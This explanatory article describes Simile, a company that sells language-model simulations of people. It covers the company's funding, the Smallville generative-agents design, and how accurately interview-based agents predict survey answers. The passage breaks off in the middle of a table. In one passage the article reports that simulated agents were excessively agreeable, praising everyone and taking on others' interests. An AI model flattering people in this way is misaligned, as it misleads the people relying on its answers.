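# Simile and the AI simulation of human behavior

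## Simile, its founders and its funding

Simile is a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells simulations of people. It interviews and surveys real people, builds a software stand-in for each one, and lets businesses question the stand-ins about products, prices, messages and policies. A pharmacy chain can ask thousands of simulated customers about a new refill reminder and get answers within hours. The company grew out of research at Stanford University. It launched in February 2026 and raised more than $300 million within six months.

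Simile's stated aims go far beyond market research. In *The Simulation Company*, the statement that accompanied the launch, the team claimed that it had "built the first AI simulation of society" and was working on a foundation model that would predict what people do "in any situation, at any scale". A foundation model is a large AI model trained on very broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks.

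### Models, agents and samples

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers train it by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to behave as helpful assistants.

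A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. It steers the model's output without changing its parameters. For example, a prompt might contain a long interview with a retired nurse in Ohio, an instruction to answer as she would, and a question about whether she would switch pharmacies. A model working from that prompt is an agent, which here means a language model instructed to answer or act as one particular person. Simile calls such an agent an "agentic twin". Elsewhere in the AI industry, "agent" usually means a model that carries out tasks with software tools. An agent bank is a collection of agents built from a sample of real people and meant to be questioned as a group.

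Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters. Engineers train an existing model further on examples of the task, in this case records of what people answered or chose. In Latent Space's *Simulation*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Simile's chief executive, Joon Sung Park, said a prompt is enough if the model already has a sound picture of how people behave and only has to react to a new setting. If that picture is wrong or missing, he said, the parameters have to change. Park thinks this is often the case, since models learn mostly from the web, where people state attitudes and leave much less trace of what they do.

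The rest of the vocabulary comes from survey research. A survey panel is a standing group of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires from time to time, usually for a small reward. Many panels take whoever volunteers. In a random sample, by contrast, chance picks the participants, and every member of the population has a known probability of selection. That makes it possible to calculate how far the sample is likely to stray from the population. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give some answer, the 95 percent margin of error is about

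1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which for 1,000 people and an evenly split question comes to 3 percentage points. With volunteers the formula has nothing to stand on, because nobody knows how the people who signed up differ from the people who did not. The polling company Gallup recruits its panel by random selection, which makes it a probability-based panel, and at its launch Simile advertised a simulation platform "anchored in" that panel.

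The n in the formula, however, counts people, not agents. An agent bank built from 1,000 interviews contains only what those 1,000 people disclosed. Asking each agent the same question a hundred times yields 100,000 answers but adds no people to the sample, so a margin of error based on 100,000 would be meaningless. The simulation also adds error whenever an agent answers differently from the person it represents. No formula gives the size of that error, so someone has to measure it by going back to real people.

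### What a customer buys

Park described a typical sale in another podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* (June 2026). The customer names a population it wants to understand, as it would with a polling firm. Simile then reaches real members of that population through panel companies and collects data from them, sometimes in as little as 15 minutes each, using open interviews ("tell me the story of your life" is a standard question) and ordinary survey questions. It builds agents from this data and loads them onto a web platform, where the customer can select a group such as Californians in their twenties and thirties and present them with a survey, an experiment or a draft advertisement. According to *The Human Layer of AI*, a post by Simile investor Bain Capital Ventures, customers see the spread of likely responses, the reasoning behind them and a level of confidence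 in the result.

Simile pays to collect a person's data and can then sell answers from that person's agent many times, and its economics depend on this reuse. Park told Latent Space that a human panelist will not sit through a thousand questions for one client. An agent will answer any number of questions, including on subjects the original interview never covered. This saves money only if the agent can use what someone said about their childhood and hard decisions to predict their answers about shampoo or mortgage rates. Park argues that some traits, such as risk tolerance, stay stable through life, but he concedes that plenty else about a person changes, including how often they went to CVS in the past week.

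Park also told Latent Space that customers want more agents mainly so that they can filter down to any subgroup, and less for statistical guarantees. The two reasons are harder to separate than he suggests. A random sample of 1,000 includes about 30 people from a group that makes up 3 percent of the population, and sampling error alone gives their answers a margin of error of 18 points, not counting any mistakes the agents make.

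Both of the February claims need qualification. Park said in August that most of the demand comes from work for which companies have always used human panels. A bank of agents that answer one at a time simulates a sample of the public rather than a society, whose members talk to, copy and obstruct one another. Simile does run simulations in which agents interact, but the "entire worlds" of interacting decisions in its launch statement were a forecast. The word "first" holds, if at all, only for simulations that run on language models, since Park himself credits the economist Thomas Schelling with simulating a segregating neighborhood decades ago, using colored dots that followed a simple rule.

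The claim about "any situation" describes work in progress, and the statement included no test or date for it. Park was more specific in June, when he told Sequoia Capital that one of the models in training should predict the result of any randomized controlled trial, an experiment that assigns treatments by chance. Even that model would cover much less than any situation, because a trial has fixed conditions and a chosen outcome to measure, and most situations have neither. In a March 2026 list of research problems it still had to solve, Simile wrote, "Today's language models do not capture the nuances of human behavior."

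### The founders

Park trained as an oil painter before starting a doctorate at Stanford in 2020, and became known for Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that he and his colleagues presented in 2023. Percy Liang, the chief scientist, is a Stanford computer science professor who led the paper that introduced the term "foundation model". Michael Bernstein, the chief product officer, is also a Stanford computer science professor and studies human-computer interaction, particularly how people behave together on online platforms. Lainie Yallen, who runs the customer side, held senior posts at the startups Hebbia and Valence, according to the company description that the software directory Toolradar reproduces.

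Liang and Bernstein were Park's doctoral advisers, and the three had worked together for about five years before they discussed starting a company. They started with a problem in social media design. A designer can test whether a button works before release, but not how thousands of strangers will treat one another once they arrive. In 2022 the group published *Social Simulacra*, which described a system that filled a planned online forum with thousands of invented personas so that the forum's designer could watch how they behaved under a given set of rules. Smallville followed a year later and gave its agents memories and daily plans.

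Park says he became convinced that there was a business in this work about six months after the Smallville paper. Social scientists were asking to run experiments on the system, and executives and board members who had seen the demonstration at Stanford wanted to know whether it could answer questions about their markets. Neither group had much use for invented townspeople. Park told Scientific American in *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* that the real test would be to simulate living humans. The researchers then built agents of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) described this work for a general audience. The agents were, in the company's usual phrase, "85 percent as accurate" as people repeating their own answers, and this result persuaded the founders that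 they could sell the technology.

Simile was founded around the middle of 2025. Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026) reported that the model had been in development for seven months when the company launched, and *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) called Simile a year-old startup in July 2026. A trade report in August described the company as five months old, counting from its launch.

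### The two rounds

Simile announced its first $100 million in funding on February 12, 2026. Index Ventures led the round, joined by Bain Capital Ventures, A\* and Hanabi Capital. Individual investors included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, the Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, Guillermo Rauch and Scott Belsky. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Simile, confirmed that the round had closed. Simile did not disclose its valuation. The only statement about how the money would be used came from Index's law firm, Fenwick, which said it would go toward advancing Simile's AI technology.

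Karpathy gave his reason for investing in a post that Observer quoted: "Why simulate one 'person' when you could try to simulate a population?" A chatbot presents one coherent personality, which its makers crafted on top of a model that learned from the writing of an enormous number of people. To predict the next word of a farmer's complaint or a teenager's diary, a model has to pick up something of how each of them writes and thinks. In principle, then, it can speak as many different people, not only as the assistant.

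Karpathy's observation is a good argument that a model can simulate people, but it does not establish how accurate the simulation would be. The people whose writing fills the web are not a random sample of any population, and a model that can produce many voices may still produce them in the wrong proportions. If a general-purpose model already had the right statistics about everyone, a customer could prompt it with a list of professions and backgrounds, and, as Park said of one such attempt to generate a billion personas, simulation would be a solved problem. He does not think it is, which is why Simile interviews people.

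The backers Li and Karpathy also had earlier ties to the company. Li co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and advised Karpathy's doctoral work, and Karpathy and Bernstein both contributed to ImageNet, the image database that made Li well known. They were well placed to judge the founders' ability, but their investment is weaker evidence about the product. The venture firms also wrote mostly about the team and the demand for the product. Index Ventures' *Life, the Universe, and Simile* cited imagination, "an all-star team" and a pull from customers that its author had not felt since the early days of the security company Wiz. It gave no measurement of how often the simulations are right.

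The second round, led by Greenoaks, came on July 30, 2026, less than six months after the first, and raised more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Daily Research News' *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) listed Index, Hanabi, Bain Capital Ventures, A\*, Factory and CVS Health Ventures as returning investors, with Definition as a new one. CVS Health Ventures is the investment arm of the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health, which is also Simile's most prominent customer. CVS presumably invested because it liked something it had seen, but the investment also gives it a stake in the product's reputation, so its executives' praise for the product is not independent.

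Simile has disclosed little about its business for a company with that valuation. Bain Capital Ventures reported that revenue had grown fivefold in the five months since launch, that the company had run tens of millions of simulations for Fortune 100 enterprises, and that its staff had passed 50. Without a dollar figure, the fivefold growth could mean a rise from $200,000 to $1 million or from $10 million to $50 million. There is also no published count of paying customers, only a list of names such as Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. The valuation therefore rests largely on what simulation might become. Park puts market research at $100 billion a year but argues that the market for simulation could be larger, because simulation could inform every decision people make about other people.

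Simile plans to spend the new money on more researchers, engineers and designers, in pursuit of its mission "to simulate all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly", and on what it calls a confidence model, which predicts how accurate each simulation will be. PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service* reported that the funding would help develop this model, while Daily Research News listed it among Simile's existing products. A working version would be very valuable to customers, but it can only learn from cases in which somebody has also asked the real people, so it should be least dependable on the novel questions for which customers most need it.

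The July valuation was still the latest in mid-September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field. The survey put the valuation of Aaru, a rival that quickly assembles simulated populations from public and licensed data, at close to $1 billion. Huxiu also noted that the industry has no common standard for checking a simulation's accuracy.

Accuracy can mean several things here, which is part of the difficulty. One measure is whether each agent gives the answers that its own person would give. Another is whether a group of agents divides the way the population does. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. Suppose 1,000 people split evenly on a question and 150 of their agents get it wrong. If the mistakes fall equally on both sides, the total is still 500 to 500. If all 150 turn a no into a yes, the simulated result is 650 to 350,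 even though just as many agents match their own person. A third measure is whether agents that talk, trade and persuade one another behave collectively as a real society would. Each agent's mistakes then affect how the others react, and a simulation of eight billion people would have to get this collective behavior right as well.

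## How the agents of Smallville remember, reflect and plan

The research behind Simile began with SimReddit, a forum simulator that Park, Morris and colleagues described in *Social Simulacra* (2022). They built it for planning new forums on Reddit, not for predicting anything. A designer typed in the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten sample members, each with a name and a short description, and could then read the invented users' conversations and quarrels.

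GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, first expanded the ten sample members into 1,000 similar ones. To start a conversation, the program picked one of them and prompted the model with that member's description, the forum's purpose and its rules. For each reply, it added the conversation so far and the replying member's description, and a weighted random choice determined whether the thread continued. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and Park told Sequoia Capital that controlling it took "weird tricks with prompting". For example, the prompt ended with an opening tag in HTML, the code used for web pages, labeled as a comment that followed the forum's rules. GPT-3 had learned from so much web text that it would write a comment to fit the label and then close the tag, which marked the end of the comment.

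Rules nudged how personas behaved. A persona described as a bully and a troll called impressionist painters idiots, but after the designer added the rule "be kind", it said only that it didn't like them much. Designers could also add a troll or a moderator to a conversation and generate several versions of what might follow.

To test SimReddit, Park and colleagues recreated 50 real forums that had opened after GPT-3's release, so that the model could not have copied them. Participants saw a real and a generated conversation side by side and picked the one they thought was real. They were wrong 41 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When paid workers wrote the fake conversations for the same forums, participants were wrong only 32 percent of the time. When the researchers left the forum's purpose and rules out of SimReddit's prompt, the error rate fell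 to 21 percent.

Sixteen people with experience of designing or moderating online spaces then used SimReddit to plan a forum of their own, and all but one revised their plan after reading what it generated. One had imagined a list of events in Pittsburgh and found invented users looking for company on sightseeing trips. This kind of help does not depend on accurate forecasts, since preparing for trolls can be useful to a moderator even if none turn up. Park and colleagues, three of whom now run a company that sells predictions, wrote that the technique would never predict how a particular community would develop, however powerful the model.

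### The memory stream

For each SimReddit user, the program gave the model a one-line description and the current thread, and nothing carried over to the next conversation. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave its agents lasting memories. It put 25 agents in Smallville, a village that looks like a simple video game, with houses, a college, a café, a bar and a few shops. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacist who loves his family, likes the old couple next door and talks local politics with a colleague. The program split this paragraph into separate statements and stored them as John's first memories.

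All 25 agents ran on the same model, a version of GPT-3.5 that also powered ChatGPT, so any difference between John and his neighbors had to come from the text in his prompts. Park and colleagues note that saying an agent "remembers" or "decides" is shorthand. A decision in Smallville is text that the model wrote in response to a prompt.

The memory stream is a running list of an agent's experiences in plain English. Each record holds a sentence and the times when the program created and last retrieved it. Most records are observations, for example that Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, is setting out the pastries or that the refrigerator is empty. The list soon outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and condensing it does not work well. The researchers asked Isabella what she was passionate about. When the model worked from a summary of everything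 she had experienced, it gave a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness. Given a few well-chosen memories instead, it had her talk about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

The program therefore scores every memory against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as will fit. The formula is

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance,

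and the researchers set all three weights to 1.

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns once, when the memory enters the stream. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as a 10. The model gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date.

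Relevance measures how closely a memory relates to the agent's current situation. A language model turns a description of each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

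These quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them. It replaces a value x with (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the agent's memories.

In this invented example, Klaus Mueller, a student in the village, is wondering what to give his friend Maria for her birthday, and his memory stream holds only three records. Each cell gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

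| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus is brushing his teeth | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.1 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria mentioned that her chessboard is broken | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.6 → 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Klaus won his place at college | 40 | 0.818 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.2 → 0.20 | 1.20 |

The chessboard's recency, for example, is (0.905 − 0.818)/(0.995 − 0.818) = 0.49. If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will be the one about the chessboard, and the model has a good chance of suggesting a new chessboard. Without the relevance column, the scores would be practically tied at 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so retrieving the chessboard memory also makes it easier to retrieve the next time.

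At a decay factor of 0.995, a memory that the program has not accessed for two days still keeps 79 percent of its recency. Rescaling stretches that narrow range to run from 0 to 1, which gives recency as much weight as the other two terms. It also makes a memory's score depend partly on the other memories being scored.

### Reflection

An agent that has only observations judges people poorly. When the researchers asked Klaus which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he met constantly but only in passing. Klaus's memory stream contained no record of what he cared about.

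Reflection supplies such statements. The program adds up the importance scores of an agent's latest observations and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. That takes seventy-six events rated 2, but only nineteen rated 8. Agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day.

The program shows the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient questions those records could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It then uses each question as a search query, retrieves the memories that score highest for it and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores each insight as a new memory, so later reflections can build on it. With reflection switched on, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in a research project.

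An insight is the model's guess, but it is stored in the stream in the same way as an event that happened, and later reflections can treat it as evidence. The record numbers let a researcher trace a bad insight back to its source, but no step in the design checks whether the records support it.

### Plans and actions

A model that chooses each action separately can produce an implausible day even when each choice is sensible on its own. When prompted for what Klaus should do at noon, the model sent him to lunch, then sent him again at 12:30 and at 1:00.

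To prevent this, the program creates a plan for each day. It gives the model a summary of the agent and of the previous day, and prompts it to outline the new day in five to eight broad strokes. The model then breaks these into hour-long pieces, and those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. For example, Eddy Lin, John's son, sets aside an afternoon for composing, and the detailed plan adds a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. Since plans often change, the program works out the fine detail only for the near future. It also stores plans in the memory stream, so an agent can retrieve them along with its observations.

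At every time step, the game sends each agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range. The program stores these as observations and uses the model to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. If John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John knows about Eddy, including that Eddy walks when he is thinking about music, and puts it in the prompt with the time and the observation. The model's output is that John could ask Eddy about his composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation one line at a time, using John's memories for his lines and Eddy's for the replies.

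The model answers with a sentence, which the game turns into movement. The program stores Smallville as a tree in which the village contains buildings, buildings contain rooms and rooms contain objects. It lists the places the agent knows and prompts the model to choose a building, then a room, then an object. Ordinary video-game software then walks the figure there. If the action uses an object, the program also prompts the model to say what happens to it. For example, the café's coffee machine may go from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby agents can observe the change, and the cycle starts again.

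### The ranking by 100 people

Park and colleagues tested the design in two ways. In the first, they interviewed agents that had lived through two days in the village. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and reflection. The agents answered them using the full design and three reduced versions: one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one without access to the memory stream. Paid online workers also wrote answers after watching a replay of an agent's life and reading its memories.

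One hundred participants each watched a replay of one agent and then saw five questions, one of each kind, with all five answers to each. They ranked each set of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players. Two versions with equal ratings should each beat the other about half the time.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
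|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the human workers and the version without a memory stream. This is good evidence that each part of the design makes answers more convincing. Reflection, for example, let Maria suggest a book on music composition as a birthday present for Wolfgang. Without it, she said she did not know what he liked, although they had talked many times.

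The result is less informative about people, because the workers were playing invented characters and the researchers had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers that failed a basic quality check. Park and colleagues describe the human answers as a minimum standard, not the best that people can do. A ranking also shows only which answer is better, so the winner could still be unconvincing. The paper puts the gap between the top and bottom versions at eight standard deviations, but that doesn't necessarily make it large. The standard deviations measure uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as rankings accumulate, not how much the participants' judgments varied.

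The interviews also revealed errors. Rajiv Patel said he had not been following the local election closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy. Tom Moreno remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but was not sure whether there was a party. In both cases the retrieval step had missed a memory that was in the stream. Other agents added details that nobody had told them. Isabella said that Sam would make a statement the next day. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbor Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist the model had learned about in training.

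### Two days in the village

The second test was an uninterrupted run of all 25 agents over two game days. It took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The researchers planted two pieces of news: Sam knew he was running for mayor, and Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. At the end, they asked every agent whether it knew about each. When an agent said yes, they searched its memory stream for the conversation where it had heard the news.

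Eight agents, including Sam, knew about his candidacy, and thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party. None of them had made up the information. Among the 25 agents, the share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Six of the 453 answers about other agents were false.

Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating the café with Maria's help. Maria had a crush on Klaus and asked him to come with her. Five of the twelve agents who heard about the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three gave a reason, such as Rajiv's upcoming art show. The other four said they were interested but never put the party in their plans for the day.

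The researchers wrote Isabella's intention to throw the party and Maria's crush into the agents' starting memories, though Park has since told the story to Sequoia Capital as if the party had been Isabella's own idea. The agents themselves handled the invitations and decorating, arranged Maria's date and arrived on time. A traditional game would have needed a script for each of these actions.

As the agents learned about more places, they chose less suitable ones, and several began having lunch at the bar. Some walked into shops after closing time, or into an occupied one-person dorm bathroom, presumably because the model treated dorm bathrooms as shared. Clearer descriptions of the places would probably fix mistakes like these.

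The agents' politeness is a harder problem. Mei Lin greeted her husband formally and ended their chats by telling him it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and eventually described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model helpful and cooperative. The agents' design may have made the problem worse, because the program regularly rewrites each agent's self-description from its memories, and an agent who agrees with everyone will collect memories of other people's interests. This habit of agreeing is a serious fault for a company that asks agents whether they would buy something.

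### Believable and accurate

Both tests were about believability, a goal the researchers took from animation and video games, where a character succeeds if the audience accepts it as alive. Nobody could have tested accuracy in Smallville, because neither Klaus nor the village has a real counterpart. There is no fact about whom Klaus would choose to spend an hour with, and nobody can tell whether news that reaches 13 of 25 people in two days is spreading too fast or too slowly.

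Believable individual agents do not necessarily form a realistic group, though Park argued in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) that "collectively they should also behave like humans". *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a later simulation of Reddit in which agents copied an early like or dislike on a comment, as people do, but more strongly. An observer watching any one agent would have noticed nothing wrong, but the group would still have given a misleading picture of how opinion spreads.

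Of the 35 studies of interacting agents that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks such as believability, and most reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg also object that researchers often check the wrong thing. A simulated forum is usually meant to show how a rule or an algorithm changes the way people treat one another, and realistic prose is weak evidence that it can. SimReddit's side-by-side comparison was stricter than many of these checks, but it too tested only whether the conversations looked real.

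Better comparisons are hard to arrange, and the old method is still used. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, compared its agents' travel decisions with those of human annotators playing the same roles, and a language model judged which were more realistic. The paper acknowledges that this does not compare the agents with real travelers.

Believable agents were enough for a game, and perhaps for a designer looking for ideas. In 2023, Park and colleagues advised that agents should never replace real people in studies or design work, and should instead be used for early prototypes or for experiments too risky to run on humans. But the people who approached them after Smallville wanted answers about actual populations. "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate," Park told Stanford HAI in 2024. Testing accuracy required agents whose answers could be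 checked, so *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the invented villagers with agents of real Americans and compared each agent's answers with those of the person it represented.

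## How often an agent gives its person's answer

The new agents are based on 1,052 volunteers from an online panel. The survey firm Bovitz filled quotas for age, sex, race, region, education and party, so the group resembled the adult population of the United States but was not a random sample of it. In the summer of 2024 each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read out questions from the American Voices Project, a sociological study, and generated follow-up questions. The script began with the participant's life story and moved on to health, money, politics and policing. Participants then filled in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American questionnaire about people's circumstances and opinions, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

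Park and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o with each transcript and had it predict that participant's answers. They first published the results in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In late 2026 they revised the paper under its current title and rebuilt the agents with Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. The best-known number comes from the first version.

### The 85 percent figure

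Accuracy here is the share of questions on which an agent picks exactly the option that its person picked. Nobody should expect 100 percent, because people are inconsistent. When participants saw the same 177 GSS questions again after two weeks, they chose the same option only 81.25 percent of the time. This share is their test-retest agreement, and Park and colleagues used it as the yardstick:

normalized accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's test-retest agreement.

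The agents gave their participants' answers 68.85 percent of the time, while participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is the source of the claim that agents match people's answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later".

The agents were therefore wrong on almost one question in three, rather than on 15 percent of questions. The 85 percent figure describes one questionnaire, and the interview had already touched on many of the same subjects. It is not the share of participants who had a faithful agent, and it doesn't show that an agent would do as well on other subjects, such as shampoo.

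A normalized accuracy of 0.85 is also hard to judge without knowing what an uninformed guess would score. The first version put random guessing at 27 percent, which is 1 divided by the average number of options, 3.7. That calculation gives the wrong result when questions have different numbers of options. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have five. The average is 3.5, which suggests 29 percent, but a guesser would get half of the first group right and a fifth of the second, or 35 percent overall. The revised paper uses the correct method and also gets 35 percent.

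Normalized accuracy can exceed 1. If someone says yes to a question nine times out of ten, independently each time, two of their answers will agree with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. An agent that always said yes would match them 90 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o agents when the question was whether a participant's mother had worked for pay while the participant was growing up. The agents matched 97 percent of the answers, a higher rate than the participants achieved when they answered the question again.

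### The revised results

That question was easy for the agents because the interviewer had asked it in nearly the same words. To remove such cases, Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of a GSS question with an interview question and dropped 27 GSS questions, including those on marital status, religion and place of birth. The GPT-4o agents' normalized accuracy on the remaining 150 questions was 0.83.

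The revision compares several kinds of agent, all running on Claude Opus 5.5. Demographic agents received only a person's age, sex, race, party and ideology. Others received the person's own short self-description, the interview transcript, or the person's answers to the personality test and the GSS, excluding the questions to be predicted. The most informed agents received both the transcript and those answers.

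The table also includes a baseline without AI, the modal answer, which gives everyone the sample's most common answer to each question. The second column of figures divides each accuracy by 79.5 percent, the participants' test-retest agreement on the 150 questions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the modal answer's accuracy and that agreement each method closes.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalized | Share of gap closed |
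|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.44 | – |
| Modal answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The interview agents' 0.87 sounds close to perfect, but a method that treats everyone as identical already scores 0.75. The gap between that method and the people themselves is 79.5 − 59.3 = 20.2 points. Interviews close 10.1 of them, or half, and the combination closes 13.5, or two thirds. This is a real achievement, because the agents had seen nobody's answers to the questions they were predicting. It is also a good deal less than 87 or 92 percent of the way. (The paper gives the interview agents 0.88, apparently because the researchers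 worked out the ratio for each person before averaging.)

Finding the modal answer requires asking people the question first, which a customer often will not have done. An older survey can sometimes supply the answer, but not for a question that nobody has ever asked. For 132 of the questions, Park and colleagues used the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS, which matched 56.3 percent of their participants' answers. The sample's own most common answers matched 57.2 percent, and the interview agents matched 68.2 percent.

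Demographic agents, which many researchers have used, beat the modal answer by barely one point. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of both demographic and interview agents by about 4 points. With either model, interview agents were roughly 9 points more accurate than demographic agents, so better models have not yet made personal data unnecessary.

Asking an agent the same question many times and averaging its answers would not remove most of its mistakes either, because its answers rarely change. When the researchers ran 200 of the interview agents a second time, 96 percent of the GSS answers stayed the same, while the people the agents were modeled on repeated only 80 percent of theirs.

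### What the interview contributes

To find out how the agents use a transcript, Park and colleagues had a model check 200 interviews for the answers to the 150 questions. The model found the answer stated outright for 10.5 percent of the questions and could find or infer it for 41.4 percent. Some inferences are almost automatic, such as whether a participant who has been on disability for 17 years has a supervisor. Others are guesses, such as a participant's view of the death penalty based on a remark about being very liberal.

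The interview is most useful for questions about facts and behavior, which interview agents answered correctly 80 percent of the time and agents with survey answers 76 percent. On political attitudes and voting, agents with survey answers did slightly better, at 69 percent compared with 67 percent for interview agents. Demographic agents reached 62 percent on those questions, so a two-hour interview added only 5 points. For a company that wants opinions, an interview is likely to add less than the overall average suggests.

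Much shorter interviews may be nearly as good. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript's questions and answers, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This is encouraging for Simile, which sometimes collects only 15 minutes of data from a person. But random deletion leaves fragments from every part of a two-hour conversation, while a real short interview would have to skip some subjects. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the agents rely almost entirely on what people said rather than how they said it.

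### Personality and money

The personality test has 44 statements and produces scores from 1 to 5 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Demographic agents missed a person's scores by 0.65 points on average, and interview agents by 0.57. Agents with survey answers missed by 0.49, even though the researchers had removed every answer about the trait in question. Agents with both interviews and survey answers missed by 0.47. Participants' own scores changed by 0.30 points in two weeks.

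Park and colleagues also report how well an agent's five trait scores correlate with its person's, where 1 is a perfect match in the pattern of high and low traits. The correlation is 0.83 for interview agents, 0.86 for the combination and 0.95 between participants' own two sets of scores. These high correlations are less impressive given that demographic agents get 0.73, presumably because most people's profiles have a similar shape. Telling people apart on a single trait is harder. Across participants, the interview agents' trait scores correlated with the real ones at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.86 between the participants' two sets of scores.

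Personal data did not help the agents predict people's choices in the games. In one game, participants divided $5 with a stranger. In another, they could send a stranger part of $3, knowing that the amount would triple and that the stranger could keep it all. They also played the stranger's role in that game. In two others, they decided how much of $4 to put into a group fund and whether to cooperate with or exploit a partner. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the agents' average error.

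| Information in the prompt | Average error in the games |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.274 |
| Self-description | 0.275 |
| Interview | 0.285 |
| Survey answers | 0.287 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.287 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the agents are too small to rank them, but none of these prompted agents beat a forecast that gave everyone the sample's average choice. The researchers had also trained a model on other participants' answers and gave it only each person's demographics. It ended up predicting the same choice for everyone in each game, and its error of 0.25 was lower than any agent's in the table.

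Interview agents did show a slight ability to tell generous people from selfish ones. Within each game, their choices had an average correlation of 0.11 with those of their people, compared with 0.04 for demographic agents and 0.44 for the participants' own repeat choices. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play, and the checking model found a basis in the transcripts for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. The weak correlation is awkward for a company that sells predictions of what customers will do with their money, since the games were the part of the test in which choices had financial consequences.

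### Who is harder to predict

An average can hide differences in accuracy between groups. The next table gives the gap in GSS accuracy, in percentage points, between the group each method predicted best and the one it predicted worst. The last column gives the same gap for the participants' test-retest agreement.

| Grouping | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | People themselves |
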